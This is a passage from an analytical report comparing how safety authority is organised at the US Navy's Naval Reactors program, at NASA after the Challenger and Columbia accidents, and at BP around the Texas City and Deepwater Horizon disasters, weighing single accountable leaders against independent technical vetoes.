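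The engineers then put their recommendation in writing. Every section with a stake in it must record its concurrence, and a formal system tracks agreements and dissents. The director receives a copy of each recommended action before it goes out, a practice Rickover began in July 1949. If someone disagrees, staff present both sides in person to the director, who decides or asks for more data.

A dissenter is thus sure of a hearing at the top but cannot halt anything. Bowman told Congress that nobody feared reprisal for disagreeing and that he gave a minority view the same weight as the consensus. But he was the person they would have had to fear, so his assurance is weak evidence. The written record protects dissenters better, because a director would find it hard to claim later that nobody had objected.

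All this assumes that the headquarters staff are technically competent. Most join straight from college. In Bowman's time, their training included two weeks at a working reactor, six months of graduate-level nuclear engineering and three weeks at a shipyard. Rickover personally chose every member of the headquarters staff and every officer who entered the program, and Bowman still made the final decision himself. In *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (2026), the current director told the Senate that he interviews hundreds of officer candidates.

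### Rickover's argument for one responsible person

Rickover held that responsibility can belong only to a single individual. Someone who shares or delegates it still has all of it, and cannot escape it through ignorance or by blaming someone else. He concluded that unless you can point to the person responsible when something goes wrong, nobody was ever really responsible.

This argument is practical as well as moral. Designers who know that a safety office will examine every drawing may check their own work less carefully, while the office may assume that they have already checked it. After an accident, each can blame the other. A single person who answers for the result cannot leave problems to someone else. That person also needs enough authority to control the result, so Rickover wanted powers in both departments.

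Rickover's argument supports making one person accountable, but it doesn't show that nobody else should have a veto. SUBSAFE has one responsible official sign each certificate and still gives the safety office a veto. Rickover's reasoning would count against that veto only if the veto made the signing official careless. It might, but the doctrine contains no evidence that it does. If the responsible person makes an honest mistake that no one else has the power to stop, knowing whom to blame doesn't protect the crew.

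### What the safety record shows

By April 2026, American nuclear ships had steamed more than 179 million miles, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026). The Department of Energy's *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* states that no vessel has had a reactor accident or radioactive release that harmed human health or the environment. That wording does not rule out a harmless accident, but Bowman claimed in 2003, when the total was 128 million miles, that there had been no reactor accident of any kind.

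Reactor-years are a better measure than miles, because a reactor can fail in port. The Canadian Record's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief* puts the total at more than 7,700, from 273 reactors. If accidents happened at random at a constant rate of one per 2,600 reactor-years, there would have been about a 95 percent chance of at least one by now, so the true rate is probably lower. But the program now looks after 96 reactors, and at one accident per 2,600 reactor-years, a fleet of that size would have one about every 27 years, so even this very good record cannot rule out a risk that most people would find uncomfortable.

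The program's record on routine radiation is also good. Mueller and colleagues report that each year since 1971 the ships and their bases have released less than 0.002 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity within 12 miles of shore. That is less than the natural radioactivity in the harbor water that one submarine displaces. Most of this evidence comes from the program itself. State monitoring and the Environmental Protection Agency's harbor surveys have agreed with the Navy's results, though the agency published its latest survey in 2005. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2002), an outside federal body, called the program a model and noted that its workers received significantly less radiation than those in the Energy Department as a whole.

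Naval Reactors' safety record covers harm from reactors, not all harm to crews. USS Thresher's reactor, a Naval Reactors plant, shut down as the submarine flooded, but the loss of the submarine is not counted as a reactor accident. A shutdown that protects the reactor can still endanger the ship, and an organization responsible only for reactors might give that danger too little weight.

It is hard to tell how much of the program's success comes from having one director, because the program has had several other advantages. One is its use of a single technology. Apart from an early submarine with a liquid-metal reactor, every American nuclear warship has used pressurized water to carry heat from the core, so engineers have had some 70 years to learn how this type of reactor fails. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) describes its reactors as small, relatively uncomplicated and so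 stable that operators need not react immediately to changes in power.

Naval Reactors designs the reactors it buys. Its headquarters engineers write the specifications, make the major technical decisions and oversee the contractors, so no supplier can sell the Navy a reactor that the Navy does not understand. In 2003, section heads had been in the program for more than 25 years on average. Designers at most companies have moved on by the time their work has been in service for years, but a Naval Reactors engineer could well still be responsible for a component then, and would have to deal with any shortcuts taken in its design.

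The program's funding has also been fairly secure. The Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists the program's Energy Department budget as $1.95 billion in 2025 and $2.13 billion in 2026, with a request for $2.39 billion in 2027. With this support, a director can choose the slower repair. The same legal powers would be much harder to use if the director had to raise money from impatient investors.

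Rickover warned against copying only one part of the program. He told Congress after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident that people were disappointed to learn he had no simple gimmick, and that each element depended on all the others. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps his testimony on file. If he was right, an organization that gave one executive control of both production and safety would be copying the riskiest part of the program unless it also had the expertise, long careers and long-term funding.

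Some of those supports are weakening. The Department of Energy says the program cut longer-term technology work over the past decade to pay for new facilities, and that skills in its industrial base have atrophied. The 22-year gap between the last submarine propulsion plant design and the next is also the longest in the program's history. People stay skilled at reactor core design by practicing it, and the department warns that the skill would be hard to rebuild.

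### Cheating at Charleston

The program's best-documented lapse took place at its training site in Charleston, South Carolina, where sailors learn to run reactors on moored ships. In February 2014 a senior enlisted sailor reported that others were cheating on a qualification exam (Military Times, *Navy probing alleged cheating on nuke reactor work*, 2014). A file of past exams and answer keys had probably gone missing between 2004 and 2006. It then circulated for at least seven years among sailors on one of the training ships (Bradley, *34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation*, 2014). The Navy implicated 78 enlisted sailors and expelled 34, and 10 more remained under criminal investigation.

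The director, Admiral John Richardson, said there was never any question that the reactors were being operated safely. The cheating seems to have been confined to one unit, and nobody has linked it to an accident. But mainstreaming is most vulnerable to this kind of failure, because it makes every operator responsible for safety. Naval Reactors therefore has to verify that every operator is competent, and it relied partly on these exams to do so.

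Bowman had described independent auditing as "virtually continuous", but PBS reported that commanding officers apparently did not know about the cheating. The accused told Richardson that they had seen little risk of being caught, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. As with the false steel tests and the bad welds, a colleague exposed the deception. The sailor came forward after seeing news of a similar scandal in the Air Force.

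### Dependence on the director

A program that gives one person this much authority depends heavily on who that person is. A poor program manager at SUBSAFE still has to get past the technical authority and the safety office, whereas a poor director of Naval Reactors would face advisers, written dissents and a small analysis section, none of which could overrule a bad decision. Two Cabinet secretaries could agree to remove the director, but they would first have to learn of the problem, and much of what they know about reactors comes from the director.

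The program has had no reactor accidents in the more than 40 years since Rickover left, under several different directors. Bowman and his successor each served about eight years, and Richardson about three. Directors must have technical experience in naval nuclear propulsion, which keeps out political appointees who do not understand the work. It also means that directors are likely to have spent their careers in the program. If its engineers came to share a mistaken belief about their reactors, the director, who has the final say, would probably share it too.

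## NASA's independent technical authority

NASA studied both Navy programs, and after losing its second space shuttle in 2003, it tried to copy part of their approach. It gave a group of senior engineers control over technical requirements and paid them with money from outside the programs they monitored. A new administrator replaced this arrangement within about two years.

NASA divides its work between programs and field centers. Programs, such as the space shuttle program, run the missions and pay for the work. Field centers, such as Johnson in Houston, Marshall in Alabama and Kennedy in Florida, employ most of the engineers and lend them to the programs. Much of the argument over safety authority at NASA has been about whether a center is independent enough of a program to check it.

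### Challenger and the "silent" safety program

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident titled one chapter of its June 1986 report "The Silent Safety Program". After many hours of testimony, the commissioners realized that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference on the evening before launch, when engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that it was too cold to fly.

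The commission attributed much of this to reporting lines and staffing. At Marshall, which managed the boosters, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. At Kennedy, most of the safety organizations reported to the supervisors who prepared the shuttle for flight. NASA's chief engineer was responsible for overall safety, but one member of the office's 20-person staff spent a quarter of their time on shuttle reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

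A separate reporting line would not have fixed everything. Inspectors found only one damaged O-ring in this type of joint during the first nine flights, but more than half the missions from the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, had damage or leaks. Nobody analyzed the trend, although Marshall's quality chief told the commission that when the data is properly assembled, it "just jumps off the page at you". The safety staff had also given up some of their own information. In 1983 Johnson's safety director submitted a change, intended to streamline the system, that ended the requirement for the program's project offices to report flight safety problems and trends to the managers at Johnson.

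The commission recommended a headquarters safety office with direct authority throughout the agency, enough staff, and independence from the programs. NASA created the office within months, but its head never got direct authority over the safety staff at the centers, who still depended on the programs for money.

### Columbia

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's external fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. The shuttle broke up during reentry on February 1, killing all seven aboard. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA's organization and culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

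While Columbia was in orbit, the engineers assessing the strike asked for pictures of the wing. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. Safety staff belonged to every group that handled the question but were "largely silent".

The board attributed that silence partly to how NASA funded safety work. Programs bought safety services from the centers, so a program's budget affected how much checking it got, and the checkers' jobs depended on the programs they checked. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had told NASA in 1990 to fund its safety staff centrally, but NASA had not done so.

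Safety staff were also poorly placed to challenge the shuttle program. One manager at Johnson Space Center held four roles across the center, the program and headquarters. The manager advised the program on safety and also ran the review held before each launch to inform headquarters whether the program's safety work was sound, which meant assessing their own work. The headquarters safety office signed the certificate of flight readiness but could not do its own detailed analysis, so safety staff had to either accept the program's conclusions without scrutiny or argue in committee against people who knew more.

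The program also controlled its own waivers. The board counted 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and its crew, and about three-quarters of them had waivers. Some waivers were unavoidable, because NASA required one for any critical part that was not fail-safe, and some parts have no practical backup. However, more than a third of the waivers had gone ten years without review.

### What the board took from the Navy

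Administrator Sean O'Keefe started the NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange to study the two Navy programs, and it issued its interim report on SUBSAFE six weeks before Columbia was lost. The Columbia board used this work and made its own comparison. It found that SUBSAFE granted few waivers and that NASA's requirements were easier to waive. Naval Reactors had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident, but NASA had no comparable training for new engineers and future managers on any of its own accidents.

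The board concluded that both Navy programs keep technical authority and funding apart from program management. That fits SUBSAFE but not Naval Reactors, where a single director controls both technical authority and program management. Naval Reactors is therefore better evidence for putting strong engineers in charge than for separating them from the people who manage the budget.

The board's third model was the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks Air Force rockets from design to launch and certifies in a letter that each is ready. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9 percent for launches checked this way, compared with 14.6 percent in the commercial sector. The figures come from a briefing at an Aerospace Corporation forum and compare different rockets and customers, so the checking may not account for the whole gap.

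The board wanted NASA to create an independent technical engineering authority. It would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and have sole power to waive them. It would also run the hazard reporting system, decide what counted as an anomaly, and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own funding and direct line authority over the shuttle program's entire safety organization.

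Neither recommendation included an explicit veto over launch. Sole control of waivers comes close, though, because a shuttle that fails a requirement cannot properly fly without a waiver. In 2002 a task force had gone further, proposing that an independent safety office hold one of three "keys" needed to certify a flight, with NASA and its main contractor holding the others. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board did not consider this perfect, but agreed that an independent body should be able to shut down flight preparations.

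### How the authority worked

NASA's independent technical authority was a network of people rather than a department. The administrator delegated control of technical requirements to the chief engineer, who issued warrants to individual experts. Some warrant holders covered a system, such as the shuttle's orbiter or its propulsion, and others covered an engineering discipline across the agency. Each warrant belonged to the person holding it, so a successor in the post did not inherit it.

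If engineers found that a valve on the orbiter was weaker than the requirements allowed, the shuttle's program manager could no longer decide to fly with it. The orbiter's warrant holder would consult the warrant holders for the relevant disciplines and get data from "trusted agents", engineers at the centers who helped with this work, then approve or refuse the departure from the requirement. A program manager who disagreed could take the dispute to headquarters. Warrant holders had equal standing with program managers on human safety. They charged their hours to a headquarters fund.

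This came close to the board's first recommendation, but NASA did not follow the second. NASA's Office of Inspector General reported in *NASA's Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2005) that the agency had "diverged from the explicit intent" of the board by leaving the shuttle's safety staff without direct funding or a direct reporting line to headquarters. The office asked the safety chief to show that oversight was still independent, and NASA's managers agreed to try.

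NASA had also founded an Engineering and Safety Center, a separate pool of specialists who investigated difficult problems. It handled 49 requests in its first six months, some from anonymous tipsters. An official there claimed "the authority to constrain a milestone or stop a flight", according to Government Executive's *Safety assessments released on four NASA projects* (2004). NASA was then still working out the details of the technical authority, so the power to stop a flight existed, at least on paper, before the technical authority's power over requirements.

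### A simulation of the authority

NASA asked a group at MIT to help it plan an assessment of the new authority. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) looked for ways the authority could fail. They defined the hazard it was meant to control as poor engineering and management decisions that lead to an accident. They mapped who at NASA was responsible for preventing such decisions and asked how each part of the organization could go wrong. The authority might approve something unsafe, forbid something safe, take too long, or make good decisions that had no effect on the hardware. Delay and excessive caution counted as risks partly because they would reduce support for the authority within NASA. In total, the group identified 250 risks.

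To find out which ones mattered most, the group built a computer model of the shuttle program with nine parts linked by feedback loops, including the launch rate, the safety budget, the skills of the staff and the authority itself. For example, a run of successful launches makes managers complacent, so they cut safety work, and risk rises unnoticed until an accident leads them to restore the funding. The group ran the model 200 times, varying the settings for the authority by up to 30 percent in either direction.

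In more than three-quarters of the simulation runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time. Its effectiveness rose quickly, slipped as managers began to treat safety as a solved problem, and eventually leveled off. In the remaining runs, its effectiveness rose and then collapsed because some combination of money, staff and support was too weak, and the decline reinforced itself. Serious accidents eventually made managers spend more on safety, but by then the authority had lost too much credibility to use the money. Its overwhelmed staff issued many waivers to keep the shuttle flying.

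The group also looked for early warning signs. The accumulation of waivers became noticeable only once risk was already climbing fast, but the number of problems awaiting investigation rose sooner. The most promising sign was whether the authority could still recruit the best engineers, since people inside an organization know which jobs carry prestige.

These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The three-quarters figure is a share of the combinations of settings, not the probability that the real authority would succeed. An earlier version of the model represented the authority as better reporting, better reviews and more power for safety staff, so that version was almost bound to show a benefit. The simulations also covered about 80 years, although NASA planned to retire the shuttle in 2010.

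The model is more useful for finding weak points, and Dulac and colleagues found some in the authority's design. Warrant holders were protected from schedule pressure, but their trusted agents, who still had project work, were not. Much of the safety analysis came from employees outside the authority. In the simulation, investigations could also arrive faster than the authority's few experts could handle them. The researchers took this as a reason to distribute technical decisions more widely, which NASA was about to do.

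### Back to the centers

Michael Griffin, an aerospace engineer, became NASA's administrator in April 2005 and soon began to redesign the authority. NASA dropped the warrants and gave technical authority to the centers' engineering organizations and to each project's chief engineer. The centers' safety organizations got authority over safety requirements.

In emails to NASA executives in 2006, Griffin set out how responsibility should be divided. The program manager had to deliver the mission within its budget, schedule and technical requirements, but could not change the requirements for safe operation. Engineers outside the program's chain of command set those requirements and reported through their center directors to the administrator. Before a flight, the technical authority would certify that the requirements were good enough, the program manager would certify that the program had met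 them, and the safety office would certify that the manager's assessment was correct. Griffin also complained that some people at the centers thought they controlled every requirement, including a mission's objectives. The program decided those objectives unless the administrator's office overruled it.

Supporters of the change argued that it gave authority to the engineers who did the technical work and made clear who was responsible. They could also point out that the warrants had not transformed the agency. *Task group panelists blast space shuttle management* (Harwood, 2005) reported that in August 2005, seven of the 26 members of the panel reviewing the shuttle's return to flight criticized NASA's leadership and "persistent cultural symptoms". But the warrants had had only a few months to change the culture, and the complaint was more about leadership than the warrants. That year, a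 space station employee told a conference of managers that there was "no buy-in at the grassroots level", according to SpaceNews.

The NASA Office of Inspector General objected that an authority relying on center directors for its independence might not be what the Columbia board had envisioned. The arrangement would work only if the directors kept strictly to their role outside the programs and avoided the informal chains of command that had contributed to the loss of Columbia. Center directors have reasons to be lenient, since a canceled or delayed program can mean less work for their center. The office was also uneasy about the timing, because NASA was moving engineering responsibilities from headquarters to the centers while budgets were tight.

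| | Columbia board's proposal | Warrant holders, 2004–05 | Technical authorities, from 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants waivers of technical requirements | One independent authority | Named experts | Engineering and safety organizations at the centers, each for its own requirements |
| Who pays | Headquarters | A headquarters fund | Sources separate from the program |
| Whom they answer to | Nobody responsible for cost or schedule | The chief engineer | Center directors, the headquarters chiefs and finally the administrator |

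NASA's new system keeps engineering judgment formally outside the program, and the agency's *Technical Authority FAQs* says that the system carries out the Columbia board's recommendation. But the board had asked for a single authority with sole control of waivers, and NASA divided that control among the centers.

### The launch of STS-121

NASA soon faced a hard decision under the new arrangement. Foam had come off the tank again in July 2005, during Discovery's first flight after the loss of Columbia, and NASA had grounded the shuttles. For the next flight, STS-121, engineers removed the long foam ramp that had shed the largest piece. They left the ice-frost ramps, smaller pieces of foam that covered the brackets holding pipes and cables to the tank. These could also shed foam, but NASA did not yet have a redesign it trusted.

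At the flight readiness review in June 2006, Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety and mission assurance, were recorded as "no go". They wanted NASA to fix the ramps before the launch. Shuttle managers wanted to test one large change to the tank before making another. Griffin heard both sides and decided to launch.

Griffin accepted that the ramps might damage the shuttle, but did not think this put the crew in much danger. If inspections in orbit found serious damage, the astronauts could stay on the International Space Station until another shuttle fetched them. He also worried that a delay would squeeze the remaining station flights into less time before the shuttle's retirement in 2010, creating the kind of schedule pressure that had contributed to both accidents. Scolese and O'Connor kept their "no go" on the record but did not try to block the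 flight, because they agreed that the crew could shelter on the station. Discovery launched on July 4 and landed safely 13 days later.

The safe landing is weak evidence of who was right. NASA had lost two shuttles in 114 flights, and even at that rate about 98 in 100 flights would return safely. The dissenters had judged the risk to the vehicle unacceptable, but they had not predicted that this flight would be lost.

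Recording the dissent still had some value here, even without a veto. Before the loss of Columbia, worried engineers had written emails that never reached the managers running the mission. In 2006 the administrator's two most senior technical advisers objected publicly before launch, and Griffin had to explain why he was flying anyway. Their objection also made the rescue plan central to the decision, because the dissenters could accept being overruled only with that plan in place.

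The lack of a veto may even have made it easier to object. An official who can ground the fleet has to weigh the consequences of being wrong and may talk themselves into approving a flight, while one who puts an objection on the record and leaves the decision to someone else can simply report their judgment. It is not clear that Scolese and O'Connor would have used a veto, given that they accepted the flight.

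The protection is weak, however, when the person at the top is mistaken. Griffin, like the director of Naval Reactors, was responsible for schedule and budget as well as safety, so every appeal at NASA ended with someone who had a stake in launching. SUBSAFE's safety office, by contrast, could have held up the certificate.

### The present arrangement

NASA now has three technical authorities, for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health. According to IAASS's *The Space Safety Institute* (2020), a proposal from an international association of space safety specialists, the people in these roles take part in a program's daily work and sit on the boards that approve changes, but the program does not fund their work as authorities. They resemble embedded staff who answer to a central function, except that they report to headquarters through the center director.

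When a safety risk remains after engineers have done what they can, the program manager must accept it first. The relevant technical authority must then consent, and the safety organization must also accept the risk. An authority who disagrees can appeal level by level, up to the administrator. Meanwhile, the program manager may continue the work "at risk", meaning that the program may have to undo it if the appeal succeeds. This avoids stopping a large project over every dispute, but the longer an appeal takes, the more work the program may have to undo if officials agree with the dissenter.

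NASA has kept one group of software checkers more separate from its programs. Since 1993, staff at a facility in Fairmont, West Virginia, have independently verified software for the agency's most critical missions. They answer to the headquarters safety office and can report faults to the programs, but they do not decide whether a mission flies.

NASA's experience with safety panels gives some reason to doubt that independence will last without constant attention. After Challenger, NASA set up a panel to review hazards in the shuttle itself. The shuttle program asked for some of its people to advise the panel. These advisers gradually became members and then began to lead it, and by 2000 the program had taken over all responsibility for the panel, according to Leveson, whom IAASS quotes.

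A similar panel for payloads, the cargo and experiments that customers flew on the shuttle, kept its independence for decades. Its chair came from the safety staff and was the only person who could sign the hazard reports. IAASS attributes the difference to the program manager's interests. The shuttle program did not build the payloads, so it lost little when the panel rejected one, but a hazard in the shuttle could delay the program's own flights.

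NASA's engineering and safety authorities jointly chair the review panels for the Space Launch System moon rocket and its Orion crew capsule. They can give interim approval to a safety analysis, but the program manager gives final approval.

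## BP before and after Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

NASA's program managers share authority with engineers outside their programs, but at the oil company BP, the managers responsible for cost and production also made most decisions about safety. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and another on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 in 2010. Hopkins, who has written a book about each disaster, argues that BP's structure contributed to both. After the second disaster, BP created a central safety department with the power to intervene in its businesses.

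### The Texas City explosion

On March 23, 2005, operators overfilled a distillation tower while restarting part of BP's Texas City refinery. Shortly before the explosion, the tower held 158 feet of liquid, but the control system showed about eight. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack, and an idling vehicle probably ignited the vapor. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) records that managers already knew the tower's level transmitter, sight glass and a pressure valve were faulty. BP's rules also required senior managers to confirm before a startup that all nonessential people had left the area. Nobody did this check, and occupied trailers stood close to the unit.

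The Texas City refinery had belonged to Amoco, which merged with BP at the end of 1998. Amoco had a large corporate safety department, including a group for process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases. The group reported to a senior vice president. BP dismantled this structure, which saved money, and gave most of the work to its business units. Voluntary committees replaced the corporate group.

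BP appointed an outside panel to examine its five American refineries after investigators urged it to. The panel's members included Leveson and Admiral Bowman, the former director of Naval Reactors. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that a plant manager had wide discretion to weigh process safety against production, budgets and schedules. BP centralized functions such as tax and accounting, but not process safety. John Browne, the chief executive, said he wanted managers to be "entrepreneurs, not bureaucrats".

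The refinery's process safety group had a manager and four coordinators, who oversaw the review of 1,500 to 2,000 changes to the plant each year. From 2001 to 2004 the group reported to a department that served several sites, and then to the refinery's new safety and environment department. BP also had process safety experts in several corporate offices, but the panel called them "weak process safety voices" with little influence over major decisions. The three executives who made many of those decisions were also responsible for the refineries' financial results.

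BP controlled spending much more centrally. In 1999 Browne told the business units to cut cash costs by at least 25 percent from 1998 levels, and Texas City cut its fixed costs by 23 percent in a year. The leader of another refinery thought the cut was unsafe and refused to make it in full, so local discretion sometimes protected safety. In late 2004 executives proposed another 25 percent cut, this time to capital spending. The Texas City manager objected, arguing for safety spending, and recovered less than half the money. Giving the center more authority would not have helped in that dispute unless someone there also argued for safety.

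### Bonuses and lost warnings

The refinery's bonus plan gave cost a weight of 50 percent and safety 10 percent. In 2003 and 2004 its only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries, which excludes deaths and reveals little about the risk of an explosion, since a refinery can reduce falls and cuts while its pipes corrode. In 2003 BP also stopped tying bonuses to the completion of process safety tasks, such as fixing problems found in reviews. The share of these tasks completed on time fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004, which the process safety manager blamed on the change.

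Warnings weakened as they moved up the company. BP's policy required each business unit leader to send the chief executive an annual safety report. In practice, the staff of the vice president for refining merged the reports, and managers of the larger refining and marketing division summarized the result for the chief executive. The 2004 summary described "real advancements" in safety but did not mention that year's three major accidents at Texas City, which killed three people.

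Some warnings never reached managers. In the five years before the Texas City explosion, the liquid in the tower rose above the range of its level transmitter in more than three-quarters of startups, and operators did not report it. A safety specialist with direct access to the chief executive could not have passed on these warnings without first hearing about them.

Other warnings did reach BP's leadership. In 2002 executives in London saw a study that raised serious concerns about a major accident at the refinery. In October 2004 the plant manager showed senior executives photographs of workers who had died there. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, executives considered intervening further but did not, because injury rates had improved. On March 15, 2005, eight days before the explosion, the refinery warned in its own safety plan that the site would probably "kill someone in the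 next 12-18 months".

CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007) reports that the investigators blamed drastic cost-cutting, while the panel found no evidence that BP had deliberately skimped on safety to save money. Both could be right, since executives who watched only injury rates could have cut essential maintenance without realizing the danger.

### Hopkins's argument

Companies often respond to accidents with campaigns to change how employees think. Hopkins argues in *Organising for Safety* that these seldom work because culture comes mainly from how an organization is structured. By culture he means a group's habitual practices, "the way we do things around here". Managers can observe and change practices more easily than beliefs, and he thinks beliefs tend to change once practices do.

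*The use and abuse of culture*, a talk by Hopkins (2018), describes an Australian railway whose drivers were strongly committed to punctuality. The railway employed many people to monitor delays, gave senior managers the figures twice a day and questioned drivers who ran late. These practices produced the drivers' commitment, which investigators found had contributed to a crash at Glenbrook, in New South Wales. BP, by contrast, ran a program a few months before the Texas City explosion that taught employees to notice and report signs of danger. Employees did so, but BP had provided no extra resources to deal with the reports, and the employees soon became disillusioned.

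Hopkins wants specialists in major hazards to have their own reporting line to the chief executive. An engineer who reports to a refinery's plant manager might recommend replacing a vent stack. The proposal would then compete with production and cost, and the manager could reject it before a more senior engineer had judged it on technical grounds. Each commercial manager further up could also weaken the warning. Safety Solutions quotes Hopkins calling for a chief risk officer with real authority at the top of the separate reporting line.

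Before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, BP's safety experts "had very little power" and lacked strong reporting lines to the center, according to Understanding Society's *Safety culture or safety behavior?* (2018). BP's small corporate staff issued guidelines but did not check whether the businesses followed them.

The railway example supports only part of this argument. It suggests that people pay attention to what their managers measure and reward. BP could have changed those incentives by rewriting its bonus plan, without changing any reporting lines. Showing whether a separate reporting line adds anything requires other evidence.

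### Safety specialists in nine companies

Balu's doctoral thesis at Hopkins's university, *The Organisational Salience and the Perceived Influence of Operational Safety Professionals*, examined how Hopkins's argument works in practice. Balu interviewed 30 professionals at nine companies in Australia's resources industry and compared specialists' places in the hierarchy with their perceived influence.

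The specialists typically could not do what was expected of them within their formal roles, so they challenged the limits of those roles or worked around them. Balu concluded that structure affects whether technical warnings get through, but so do support from leaders, management systems and the specialist's personal credibility. Companies widely expected safety staff to be persuasive, which Balu took as a sign that those staff were unlikely to be given much authority.

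These findings support Hopkins's account of the problem more than his remedy. If a chief executive's support can make up for specialists' weak position on the organization chart, a strong position might achieve little under an indifferent chief executive. The thesis also measured perceived influence, which may not match the influence specialists actually had and is an even less reliable guide to the number of accidents.

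### Three situations in an oil company

*How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, by Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo, reports a 2016–2017 study of an unnamed oil and gas company, based on observed meetings, staff interviews and documents. Each operating unit's safety manager reported to the unit's general manager (a solid line on the organization chart) and only communicated with the corporate safety department (a dotted line). Human resources managers had the opposite arrangement, with a solid line to headquarters. Units that disliked the advice of one group of safety experts sometimes asked another.

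In one case, facility A's safety system had two pumps and needed one, while facility B's had three and needed two. Each facility then had a pump out for repairs. A's staff analyzed the added risk and paid for a temporary backup. B's staff filled out a form concluding that nothing important had changed, and kept operating for almost two months until the regulator shut the facility down.

The researchers did not calculate which facility was in more danger, but a simple example suggests it was B. If each pump independently fails 5 percent of the times it is needed, A's system, which relied on its one remaining pump, would fail 5 percent of the time. B's system, which needed both of its remaining pumps, would fail almost 10 percent of the time. The two facilities had the same corporate structure, yet A's staff acted sensibly, so decentralization allowed B's mistake but did not make it inevitable.

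In the second situation, the company's engineers had tightened a standard so that crews working on wells always had to separate out the gas and burn it in a flare. One production unit had too few flares. Rather than get more, it approved a waiver to release the gas into the air at a well that would have needed a flare even under the old standard. The only safeguard was to monitor the gas with portable detectors and stop work if it neared a flammable level, but nobody did the monitoring. The gas ignited two hours after work began, and the fire severely injured two operators. The unit had approved three such waivers in two months without consulting the engineers who wrote the standard.

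The people who needed the waiver could grant it to themselves. This is the strongest evidence in the study for separating technical authority from line management. If the request had gone to the people who wrote the standard, its reviewers would have understood the danger and would not have had to keep the well on schedule.

In the last situation, which ended better, two senior production executives asked the corporate safety department to look for bad maintenance practices. Its expert found that crews were removing and replacing bolts on pressurized pipe joints under a procedure that left out important requirements of an industry standard. The executives suspended the work despite the expensive delay. Monteiro and colleagues point out that the unsafe procedure had stayed in use until these executives asked for the review. The expert also needed them to stop the work, so the case shows how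 much safety depends on senior executives.

In the second part of the study, Monteiro and colleagues propose that safety experts work at the operating units but report to senior specialists, in an independent line that runs to the top of the company. In the terms used earlier, these experts would be embedded staff under a central function.

### What the case studies can support

Case studies are good for showing how an accident happened, because investigators can trace, for example, a waiver from the person who requested it to the fire it led to. They are much worse for showing how often a structure causes accidents, because researchers usually pick companies that have already had one. Many decentralized companies may have avoided disaster, and some centralized ones may have had one. Monteiro and colleagues chose their company for its decentralized safety function, not because of an accident,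 and then looked for examples of the harm decentralization did. Hopkins co-wrote the study, so it is not an independent test of his theory.

The Independent Safety Review Panel unintentionally provided a better comparison. It surveyed employees at all five refineries, which had been under BP's structure for about six years or more. The table gives the percentage who agreed with each statement.

| Refinery | Owner before the mergers | "A culture exists that encourages raising process safety concerns" | Short-term financial goals do not compromise process safety |
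|---|---|---|---|
| Toledo | BP | 67 | 54 |
| Texas City | Amoco | 72 | 56 |
| Whiting | Amoco | 87 | 69 |
| Carson | ARCO | 86 | 80 |
| Cherry Point | ARCO | 95 | 83 |

Structure alone cannot explain such large differences between BP's refineries. At Texas City, 24 percent of full-time safety and environmental staff said they could not challenge refinery management over process safety without fear of the consequences, compared with none at Cherry Point.

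Hopkins could reply that Cherry Point and Carson still benefited from ARCO's centralized safety system, which BP had replaced, and that Toledo, which had been under BP longest, did worst on both questions. But he also says that culture changes quickly once leaders change their behavior, and the panel found that the good cultures at the two ARCO refineries largely predated BP's purchase. Amoco also had a centralized system, yet Texas City's maintenance spending fell by 41 percent between 1992 and 1999, mostly under Amoco. Frequent leadership changes may also have contributed, since Texas City had eight plant managers in six years.

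*The Path to Disaster* (Hudson and Hudson, 2013) argues that BP's crew could have closed the Deepwater Horizon well safely if the company had rigorously applied its existing management system. On this view, BP needed better execution more than reorganization. Hopkins's theory would explain the poor execution, since managers under commercial pressure are less likely to follow a system that no independent party enforces. The two explanations are compatible but lead to different remedies.

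Defenders of decentralization also argue that sending every decision to headquarters overloads senior managers and slows the response to local problems. Placing specialists at the sites partly answers this objection, but disputes would still have to go up the reporting line, and a slow decision can be dangerous when equipment is failing.

The case studies show that commercial managers can block or weaken safety warnings, and that this has contributed to serious accidents. To learn how much a separate reporting line reduces the risk, researchers would need to compare many companies, as some have done with banks.

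### BP's new safety function

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas escaped from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon. The blowout preventer, a device meant to seal the well in an emergency, failed, and the rig sank two days later.

BP had already strengthened its central safety staff after Texas City, partly by appointing a new safety chief. But in October 2009 regulators fined the company a record $87 million for failing to correct hazards at the refinery, according to testimony at a U.S. Senate hearing. Having a central safety staff was evidently not enough to make BP's business units fix known problems.

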